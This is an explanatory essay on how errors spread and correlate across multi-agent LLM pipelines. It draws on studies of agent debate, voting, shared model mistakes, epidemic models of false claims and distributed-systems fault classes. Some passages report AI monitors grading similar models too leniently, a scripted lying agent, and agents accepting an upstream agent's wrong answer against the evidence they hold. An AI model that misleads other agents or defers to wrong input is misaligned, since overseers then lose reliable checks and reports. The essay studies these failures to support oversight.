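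Agents could check each other by comparing answers. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks in which groups of agents worked on questions about medicine, finance, ethics, general knowledge and programming. In the standard debate, each agent first answered alone and gave a confidence score. From the second round on, the agents saw each other's answers, scores and explanations, and could revise their own. The debate ended when they agreed or after at most five rounds, when a moderator chose an answer.

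Pitre and colleagues used language models to label the errors in 3,211 debates that went beyond one round and ended with a wrong answer, then compared them with 500 multi-round debates that ended correctly. Even among the correct debates, 91.2% contained at least one error.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning or a misread task | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
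| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Premature consensus means the agents converged without verifying the answer. Persistent wrong framing means they kept a flawed interpretation after a correction or a competing interpretation appeared. Of these errors, persistent wrong framing is the closest to a silent misunderstanding, although it differs in that some agent had offered an alternative.

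The contrast in the last two rows is probably too strong. The labelling model had the outcomes of the failed debates but not of the successful ones, and a labeller who knows that an answer is wrong is more likely to call the agreement premature. A group that keeps a wrong framing to the end also rarely reaches the right answer, so part of that difference follows from the definition. The comparison excludes the programming tasks, leaving 2,277 failures. Still, the equal rates in the first two rows suggest that the labelling method didn't inflate every kind of error.

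Pitre and colleagues found that most errors in the first round were individual mistakes in reasoning or framing. Errors peaked in the second round, when the agents had just seen each other's answers. In that round, mistakes in reasoning and evidence became less common, and consensus errors became more common. In later rounds, agents failed to recover more often. Agents that had agreed too early were later 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as agents in comparable debates. Pitre and colleagues also trained a model to give early warning of premature consensus.

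The agents were right 82% of the time when they agreed in the first round and 46% of the time when the debate continued. This shows that agreement can be useful evidence when the agents reach it separately. The lower accuracy after further debate doesn't mean that discussion does harm, because agents are more likely to disagree on hard questions.

Discussion corrected more answers than it spoiled, turning a wrong initial majority into a right final answer in 20.7% of debates and a right majority into a wrong answer in 3.6%. Ethics questions were the exception, with 3.3% corrected and 12.3% spoiled. One possible reason is that agents can't look up the answer to an ethical question. On two sets of factual questions, giving agents access to sources cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

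Larger groups overruled correct minorities more often. The table counts debates in which an agent outside the majority began with the right answer. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Agents | Group ended up right | Group ended up wrong | Share that ended right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% of debates | 11.4% of debates | 41% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% | 22% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% | 12% |

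Such a minority existed in about a fifth of debates regardless of group size, so larger groups didn't simply have more minorities to overrule. If one of seven agents realised that "price" meant the price per seat, it would probably lose the argument.

*Rising confidence.* On a scale of 0 to 100, the agents' average confidence rose by 5.5 points to 93.1 in debates that ended correctly, and by 10.5 points to 89.3 in debates that ended wrongly. This implies starting averages of about 88 and 79, so discussion shrank the gap from nearly nine points to under four. A monitor that used confidence to find wrong answers would therefore work better with scores from before the discussion.

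Many of these agents ran on small models, ranging from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-OSS with 120 billion, all well behind the leading models of 2026. The exact rates probably don't apply to stronger agents, which need their own tests.

### A vote of five agents

A pipeline can avoid peer pressure by having agents vote without any discussion. Suppose that five agents each decide whether to renew the licences, and that each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is

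10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

The vote therefore reduces the error rate from 10% to under 1%. A unanimous vote is even better evidence. All five agents are right 59% of the time and all five are wrong once in 100,000 votes, so about one unanimous decision in 59,000 is wrong.

Now suppose every error comes from the same misreading. In 10% of renewals, all five agents read "price" as the total bill and decide wrongly, and in the rest they all decide correctly. Each agent is still wrong 10% of the time, and now the majority is too. The vote is always unanimous, so unanimity gives no information about whether a decision is correct.

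In a mixed case, half of each agent's errors come from the shared misreading, so all five agents are wrong together in 5% of renewals. In the other 95%, each agent errs independently with probability 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%.

| Source of errors | Majority wrong | Wrong when unanimous | Wrong when split |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.86% | 0.002% | 2.1% |
| Half shared | 5.1% | 6.5% | 0.6% |
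| All shared | 10% | 10% | Never split |

In the mixed case, a unanimous decision is about eleven times as likely to be wrong as a split one, because the shared misreading always makes every agent vote the same way. If the company asked the purchasing manager to review only the split votes, the manager would catch nearly all the wrong decisions if the errors were independent. With half the errors shared, the manager would review 22.5% of the decisions and catch only 2.5% of the wrong ones. Adding more agents wouldn't help much, since even a thousand of them would be wrong in the 5% of renewals that they all misread.

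The calculation assumes that all renewals are equally hard apart from the misreading. In practice, a split vote often means the question is difficult, as it did in the debates, so the manager should still look at split votes, but without trusting every unanimous one.

### How alike are copies?

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when many are possible. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. These agents had nearly identical instructions, and Anthropic expects more variety among agents with different backgrounds. But a company that runs five copies on the same licence request also gives them nearly identical instructions.

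*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this similarity weakens a vote. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and the study combined the programs in groups of three or five. It then divided the actual gain from voting by the gain expected if the models' errors were independent.

Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the possible gain. Groups from a single model achieved 27% with three programs and 24% with five. Varying the prompt barely helped, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Designers should therefore not count five copies of a model with different prompts as five independent opinions. The problems had precise specifications, so these failures occurred without the ambiguity that causes trouble in the licence case.

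### The missile program experiment

Engineers had this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of their outputs. The method works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether they do.

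Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Every program was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

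People who work separately can still find the same part of a problem difficult. The students had instructions not to discuss the work, but every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle at the chosen point can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of the two possibilities. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute exposed ambiguities in it, and they didn't think ambiguity explained the shared faults.

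Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, later accused some supporters of the method of making inaccurate statements about their work. Their original conclusion covered only one small program. They warned that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but did not claim that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They obtained 48 working programs from five coding tools, several model families and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115.

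Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The agents computed the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If the points lie almost on a line, the circle through them is enormous, while the smallest circle containing them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs produced by different companies' tools.

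Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. In each language, there were also 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed. Voting probably removed most of the isolated mistakes and left the shared one, which would remain if the company never compared the programs with a correct reference.

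### Different models, similar mistakes

Models can make the same mistakes even when different companies trained them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one set of results, covering 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

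When two models are usually right, they will agree often for that reason alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability.

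Goel and colleagues also found that models gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model got 51% of the questions right in multiple-choice form and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. The effect remained after they took accuracy into account. A monitor may therefore be too lenient with an agent that resembles it.

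These models are old, but newer results are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42 (0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together), about the same as the 0.40 between two Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a weaker open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the weaker model also made more errors.

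A standard formula gives a rough idea of what this costs. If *n* votes have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. Five judges with a correlation of 0.42 are therefore worth about 1.9 independent judges. In the licence vote, the half-shared case has a correlation of about 0.47, so it isn't far from what researchers have measured.

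Even that correlation may make a group look safer than it is. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 leading models in a group were wrong on the same questions about 3% of the time, far more than their average correlation would predict. Voting can't remove errors that every model shares. The estimate rests on only 22 questions across two sets, though, and the answer key may have been wrong for some of them.

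Voting can also do worse than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer could look like the consensus.

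Choosing models for their differences reduces false agreement somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that more diverse groups reached fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks tested. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. The diverse groups also gave slightly fewer right answers there and left 5.5 more questions per 100 without an answer. That may be a good trade for a company that can refer unresolved cases to a person, because the disagreement is visible.

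### Will stronger models solve this?

Two Anthropic experiments from August 2026 use a range of Claude models to test whether these faults are limited to weak models, or whether stronger ones also misjudge when to trust another agent and when to doubt it.

*Scattered facts.* Groups of four agents had to choose between two options in situations such as hiring someone or buying a property. The facts the agents shared favoured the worse option. Each agent also held facts the others lacked, and these were decisive in favour of the better option. In each of 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed the choice and then voted.

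Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest performer, chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, less often than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. The groups failed because agents didn't share what they alone knew, or because the others didn't give it enough weight. Human groups have the same weakness and tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

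*A lying source.* In the other experiment, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle find the liar by noticing contradictions. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%. Newer models generally did better.

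The results support the optimistic view more than Anthropic's conclusion that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from greater intelligence would suggest. Mythos 5 more than doubled every other model's score when the facts were scattered across agents, and a future model might do even better. But groups of Mythos 5 agents failed in about 15% of episodes that a single agent could solve, so having to pass facts between agents still substantially reduced performance.

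Agreement between stronger models is also not better evidence that an answer is right. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the work on correlated errors suggests that they share more of the mistakes they still make. Users could therefore see fewer wrong answers overall but find the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing models.

In both experiments, someone could also have looked for the flaw in the information, because the missing facts were in the group and the lies contradicted other reports. Five agents that all misread "price" have neither clue. More scepticism wouldn't necessarily help, and Anthropic points out that it could make the problem of missing facts worse. An agent that trusts its colleagues less will believe fewer lies, but it may also dismiss the one colleague who has the decisive fact.

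## How an error spreads through a pipeline

How far one agent's mistake spreads depends on whether later agents repeat or correct it. Later agents may also replace a right answer with a new mistake. In some experiments, a planted claim reaches nearly every agent, while in others, ordinary errors become rarer from one agent to the next.

### A chain of handoffs

Suppose each handoff preserves the meaning of a message with probability 0.98. The probability that the meaning is preserved through ten handoffs in a row is then 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. At 0.95 per handoff, it falls to about 0.60. A misreading rate that looks harmless in a test of one handoff can therefore spoil a large share of runs.

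The calculation assumes that losses at different handoffs are independent, and that no agent restores a lost meaning. The second assumption is too pessimistic. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes at a handoff: the receiver passes on the sender's error, corrects it, or overrides a correct answer with a wrong one. The last column of the table includes correction, assuming that a receiver restores a lost meaning 10% of the time.

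| Handoffs | 98% kept, no repair | 95% kept, no repair | 98% kept, 10% repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 92% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 88% |
| 20 | 67% | 36% | 85% |

A long enough chain almost always loses the meaning if errors are never repaired. With repair, the share of runs that end with the right meaning levels off at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or about 83%, as the chain grows.

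A chain's reliability also depends on whether its agents' errors are independent. Suppose all ten agents run on one model, and 2% of instructions contain a phrase that this model always misreads. Each handoff still keeps the meaning 98% of the time, and so does the whole chain, because an instruction that survives the first handoff survives them all. At the same error rate per handoff, shared errors therefore make a chain safer than independent errors do, although they ruin a vote. However, no later agent will repair the misreading, since they would all read the phrase the same way.

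### Agents that read each other

In many systems an agent hears the same claim from several others, over several rounds. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled this much as epidemiologists model an infection. Their model follows a single false claim and gives each agent a probability of holding it. Two things can happen in each round:

- An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability *δ*. This covers forgetting, self-correction and outside checks.
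- An agent that doesn't hold the claim may adopt it from any agent whose messages it reads. Each of those agents that holds the claim gets one chance to pass it on, with probability *β*.

If *k* of the agents it reads hold the claim, an agent avoids adopting it with probability (1 − *β*)ᵏ. Writing *sᵢ*(*t*) for the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*, the full rule is

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *sⱼ*(*t*))],

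where the product runs over the agents that agent *i* reads.

Xie and colleagues fitted *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025 to a group of five agents who all read each other. In each round, *β* is the probability that an agent adopts a claim from any one agent who holds it, and *δ* is the probability that an agent who holds the claim drops it. If one agent starts with the claim, the average probability of holding it across the group is 20%. After one round, that agent still holds it with probability 0.975 and each of the others holds it with probability 0.37, so the average is 49%. The average reaches 78% after two rounds and 92% after three. Repeated exposure drives the growth, because when the other four agents all hold the claim, the fifth adopts it within one round with probability 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 84%.

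While few agents hold the claim, a simpler condition describes whether it tends to grow:

*β* × spectral radius > *δ*.

The spectral radius measures how strongly messages multiply as they circulate. If every agent starts with the number 1, and each step replaces an agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads, the spectral radius is the average factor by which the numbers grow per step in the long run. When five agents all read each other, each number goes from 1 to 4 to 16, so the spectral radius is 4. The left side of the condition is then 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, about 59 times *δ*. To stop the early growth without raising *δ*, *β* would have to fall below 0.00625, meaning an agent would adopt a claim less than once in 160 exposures.

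The condition does not work for the most common kind of pipeline, a one-way chain in which each agent reads only the one before it. The first agent reads no other agent, so its number becomes 0 after one step. The second agent's number becomes 0 after two steps, and all five are 0 after five. The spectral radius is therefore 0, and the condition can never hold. Yet Xie and colleagues tested a chain of this kind, and the planted text reached 92% coverage.

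The two facts are compatible because the condition tests whether a claim keeps multiplying, which requires a loop. A claim that moves down a chain can't come back stronger, but it can cause harm by passing through each agent just once. A designer who relied on the condition alone would wrongly conclude that one-way pipelines are safe.

It is more useful for spotting unintended loops. The licence pipeline is a one-way chain of four agents, so its spectral radius is 0. Suppose the fourth agent saves a note, "price cap applied to the total bill", in a memory that the second agent consults before next year's renewals. This link creates a loop, which raises the spectral radius to 1. By the condition, the misreading can then sustain itself from year to year if *β* is greater than *δ*.

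### What the fitted figures measure

To estimate *β* and *δ*, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted another agent as having adopted it once its output contained the codeword. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Spectral radius | *β* | *δ* | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
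| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | Depends on the links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| All read each other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The model follows the observed curves closely, but this is an easy test because the researchers fitted two parameters to four points in each arrangement. They also interpret *β* as a trait of the agents, separate from how the agents are connected. If so, *β* should be similar in every row, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92. Perhaps an agent with only one message to work from is more likely to repeat everything in it.

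The bigger limitation is that the codeword has no meaning, so no evidence could lead an agent to reject it. The low values of *δ* are therefore weak evidence of how agents correct false claims. An agent that quoted the codeword and wrote "ignore this code" would also count as having adopted it. Other measurements can have a similar fault. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a travel-planning team in which a booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination, and an automatic judge counted a report of the error as a hallucination. Counting this way exaggerates how far an error spreads and penalises the agent that noticed it.

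In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues used a more realistic claim and didn't count explicit rejections as adoption. They gave the first agent in a team standing instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source. They tested six frameworks, including teams with a reviewer. In five of them, every agent had adopted the notice by the end, and in the sixth, an average of 89% had.

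In two frameworks with a central coordinator, the infection rate was 100% when a notice started with the coordinator, but 9.7% and 15.9% when it started with a worker. A coordinator that misread "price" would probably mislead every worker, while a mistake by the agent that files contracts might not spread.

These results are good evidence that agents pass on what they have no reason to doubt, but weaker evidence about misreadings, because an agent has good grounds to trust its own standing instructions. Xie and colleagues describe their growth condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction of risk. They also propose a defence that traces each claim to its origin.

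### Chains in which errors became rarer

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studies hallucinations, which are plausible claims that the evidence doesn't support. In the main experiment, the researchers planted no errors. They ran 500 chains of agents, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version.

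The researchers split every answer into individual claims and scored each one by comparing it with reference facts and by asking a language model to judge it. The average of these scores is the hallucination score, which ranges from 0 to 1. In the three-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, while a separate measure of factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. In the two-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy barely changed.

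Part of the fall comes from the choice of models. The average for LLaMA-3-70B is identical to the average for third agents, and the other averages fit the same pattern, so it seems GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. The last agent may have done better because it was LLaMA rather than because it could improve on earlier answers.

A test with all six orders of the three models helps separate the effect of an agent's position in the chain from the effect of which model comes last. Chains that ended with LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 had scored about 0.42 when it wrote first, so it did better, with a lower score, when it had two earlier answers in front of it. Very roughly, 0.09 of the fall of 0.15 seems to come from position, and the rest from which model comes last.

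Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims from one agent to the next to see what became of them.

| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
| Kept it | 21.3% |
| Weakened it | 19.4% |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4% |
| Made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
| Distorted or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed its meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

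Correction was the most common outcome, about five times as common as making a false claim worse. The table also suggests why accuracy could slip while the hallucination score improved. An agent that deletes a doubtful sentence lowers the score without adding anything true, and agents that edit freely also damage some correct claims. Deletion can be a serious fault in a pipeline. If an agent doubted the words "per seat" and removed them, its summary would contain no false claim but would omit the part that mattered.

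### What the figure of 17.2 measures

The claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times with a coordinator, comes from a third study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. In an independent team, several agents work on the task separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator directs the other agents and checks their work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct contact between workers.

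Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. Independent teams therefore cannot fail 17 times as often as a single agent. The third column below shows the actual ratios, calculated from the average success rates.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | "Error amplification" in the trace |
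|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. They define the much larger figures as a measure of the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents, which they estimate from the text of the recorded runs. The 17.2 isn't a multiple of the total work either, since independent teams took only 58% more turns than a single agent.

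Even this definition fits independent teams badly, because their members exchange no messages and the study gives them a coordination failure rate of zero. Their errors reached the final output because nothing in the system compared the answers, not because one agent misled another. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, the amplification figure had no significant relationship with success, so it is a poor basis for predicting how often a pipeline will fail.

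In the same study, coordination failures, which include misread messages, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. The hybrid rate may be high because workers get messages from both the coordinator and each other, and the two can conflict. Agents also left out information that an earlier step had established, at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in teams with a coordinator, so a coordinator seems to prevent more omissions than it causes misunderstandings.

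Teams whose agents communicated also made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams of independent agents made 4.6% more. Agents that read each other's work corrected some of the errors in it, so the study that people might cite for a seventeenfold spread of errors partly supports Jamshidi and colleagues.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in where the error comes from, what later agents can see, and whether anything can show that a claim is wrong. The licence renewal shows how each difference matters.

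A planted error is convenient because the experimenter knows exactly what to look for. The other agents often have no information that contradicts it, as with the codeword, so they pass it on. A natural error on a factual topic may come from a gap in one model's knowledge that another model can fill. This makes planted errors look more persistent, but with misreadings, natural errors can persist more. If the second agent renews because of a strange note in its own instructions, a third agent without that note may read the manager's sentence correctly. But a third agent running on the same model will probably repeat the misreading if it was simply the model's most likely interpretation of the sentence.

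Later agents can correct an error only if they have something to compare it with. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original prompt, but in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) each agent got only its predecessor's text. In that setup, 60.7% of the errors survived without any checking and 58.4% survived a check at the end, because the agents' rewriting had already removed the information a checker would need. In the licence pipeline, a third agent that receives only "approved, within the cap" also has nothing to compare that decision with.

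In the experiments in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), receiving agents often adopted an upstream agent's wrong answer even though they had enough evidence to correct it. Some reasoned step by step, cited the correct evidence and then accepted the wrong answer. An agent that behaved this way could note that the price per seat had risen from $100 to $112 and still file the contract as within a 5% cap on price increases.

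Finally, evidence within the pipeline can't settle some claims. What the manager meant by "price", for example, isn't in any reference work. By contrast, most facts about photosynthesis are in reference works and in what the models have learned, so a later agent has a good chance of correcting an earlier one. Even among factual topics, though, the average hallucination score ranged from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes. The table compares the misreading of "price" with an arithmetic error, such as a total bill of $19,720 instead of $20,720.

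| What the third agent receives | Can it find the arithmetic error? | Can it find the misreading? |
|---|---|---|
| "Approved, within the cap" | No | No |
| The approval, seat counts and prices | Yes, by multiplying | No, because it doesn't know the rule |
| All of these and the manager's sentence | Yes | It can notice two readings, but only the manager can choose |

More context completely solves the arithmetic problem, but at best it makes the misreading an open question. Agents probably repair misread meanings less often than the rates Jamshidi and colleagues found for factual errors.

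A correction can also come too late. In a chain that rewrites a text, the last agent can undo whatever the first one did, but in the licence pipeline the second agent has already renewed the contract. Even when nobody has signed anything, work based on the error accumulates. Xie and colleagues measured how many rounds of messages contained a planted error before a correction arrived. They counted 1.0 rounds for a correction at step 2 and 3.9 for one at step 6. The increase is largely due to how they counted, but it gives an idea of how much a late correction has to undo.

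Since so much depends on the arrangement, a company can't apply a value of *β* from one study to its own pipeline, but it could measure how its own agents respond to wrong input. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) analyses spread as the result of how each agent revises what it receives. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured these responses for three Qwen models in six workflows and used them to predict how errors would affect the whole system. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual effects (1 would mean a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that didn't use the local measurements.

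Those tests used knowledge and reasoning questions, for which wrong input is easy to produce. To apply the method to misreadings, a company would need test messages whose intended meaning it already knows, such as the practice offers described earlier.

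## What distributed systems teach about faults that raise no alarm

Long before there were AI agents, engineers studied how errors pass between machines in distributed systems, where several computers work on one task and communicate only by messages. They have good tools for keeping such systems running when parts fail, but most of these tools work only when there is a visible sign of trouble, and a misread licence instruction doesn't produce one.

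### Where a misreading fits

Engineers classify faults by what the other machines can observe.

| Class | What the faulty machine does | Example from the licence pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stops and sends nothing more | The second agent's program dies before it decides |
| Omission | Fails to send or receive some messages | The vendor's offer never reaches the second agent |
| Timing | Answers correctly but too early or too late | The second agent approves the offer after it has expired |
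| Arbitrary, or "Byzantine" | Anything at all | The second agent reports a renewal to one agent and a refusal to another |

Each class includes the ones above it. For example, a crash is an omission that never ends. The name "Byzantine" comes from a thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

The second agent in the licence renewal kept running, received every message and answered on time in the right format, so its fault can only belong to the last class. That class also covers machines that conspire or send conflicting messages, but the second agent told everyone the same thing and followed every rule of the protocol.

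*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) therefore proposes a separate class, the "epistemic fault", for a participant that obeys the protocol but makes a wrong judgment. In the paper's example, several AI validators review a request to give a software account permission to change a live system. Each validator receives the same evidence, signs its vote and answers before the deadline. They approve the request, although it breaks a rule that keeps two parts of the system apart. The licence misreading fits this class well.

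By contrast, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats wrong model answers as crash faults because they are "incorrect but not adversarial". In theory, this means defending against them takes fewer resources. But unlike a crashed machine, a model that is wrong still gives an answer that others can act on.

### Tools that wait for a sign of trouble

*Timeouts and failure detectors.* Each machine sends regular short messages called heartbeats to a failure detector. If none arrives within a set time, the detector marks the machine as suspect. It can be wrong even about crashes, since a slow machine can look like a dead one. Timeouts work just as well for an agent that hangs, but they don't catch an agent that misreads an instruction and answers promptly. A strict timeout might even make misreadings more common, because an agent that stops to ask which price the manager meant takes longer than one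 that guesses.

A retry sends a failed request again. A circuit breaker stops requests to a service after several failures, waits, and then lets a trial request through. Both act only when requests fail, so neither would have responded to the licence renewal, which succeeded.

Retries can also create problems when two systems interpret a request differently. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes a data-processing system, Flink, that requested computing capacity from a resource manager, YARN, every 500 milliseconds. When YARN took longer to respond, Flink treated the unanswered requests as unmet and sent all of them again, plus more. YARN ended up with thousands of requests. An AI agent may also interpret the same instruction differently on the second attempt, so a retry after a harmless network fault could change its decision.

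A checksum is a short number calculated from a piece of data. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result shows that the data changed on the way. In the licence run, the manager's sentence arrived intact, so the checksums would have matched. Checksums can still help where agents are supposed to forward an instruction word for word, since a mismatch would reveal that a coordinator had paraphrased it, but they can't distinguish a good paraphrase from one that loses the words "per seat".

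### Acknowledgements and the end-to-end argument

An acknowledgement tells the sender that something happened to its message, but not what happened. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, illustrate the problem with a file transfer from computer A to computer B. The network can check every packet, but the file can still be damaged on either disk, in memory, or by a software error. The reliable solution is for B to save the file, read it back from its own disk, and send A a checksum of what it read. A compares this with the checksum of the original and starts again if they differ.

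This check is necessary no matter how reliable the network is, and it also catches the network's errors. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that only the programs at the two ends can fully guarantee this kind of function. Checks in between may save time but can't replace the check at the ends.

Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assumed that their network delivered files reliably because it used checksums on each link between gateways. But one gateway swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data in its own memory. The checksums didn't detect the error because the gateway calculated them after the swap. The fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare the files with old printouts by hand.

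The same reasoning applies to acknowledgements. ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent the sender an acknowledgement when it delivered a message. This was of little use to application programs because it didn't show whether the receiver had acted on the message, which only the receiving program could confirm.

For an agent pipeline, even "I did it" isn't enough. The first agent could receive any of these replies after the licence renewal:

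| Reply | True? | Could the sender find the misreading? |
|---|---|---|
| "Message received" | Yes | No |
| "Renewed" | Yes | No |
| "Renewed 185 seats at $112, up from $100" | Yes | Yes, if it knows what the manager meant |

The end-to-end argument implies that the important check is whether the signed contract matches what the manager intended. Checks at each handoff can all pass even when it doesn't, as the link checksums did at MIT.

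A file transfer is easier to check than an agent pipeline. Computer A still has the original file, so a program can compare it with the copy, but no agent in the pipeline has a copy of what the manager meant. Computer A can also send a damaged file again, whereas the company can't easily take back a signed contract. So an agent pipeline needs its check before any step it can't undo, even though the usual advice is to check at the end.

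Intermediate checks can also reduce the need to resend whole files. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only about 37% of the time. Saltzer and colleagues therefore accept some checking along the way, as long as nobody relies on it for correctness.

They also show that the right design depends on whether the receiver can ask the sender questions. A telephone network can let a few damaged sounds through, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. A system that records messages needs greater accuracy, because the speaker has gone by the time anyone listens. An unattended pipeline is more like the recording, because its agents can ask questions but seldom do, as the experiments with unclear instructions showed.

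### Two generals who can never be sure

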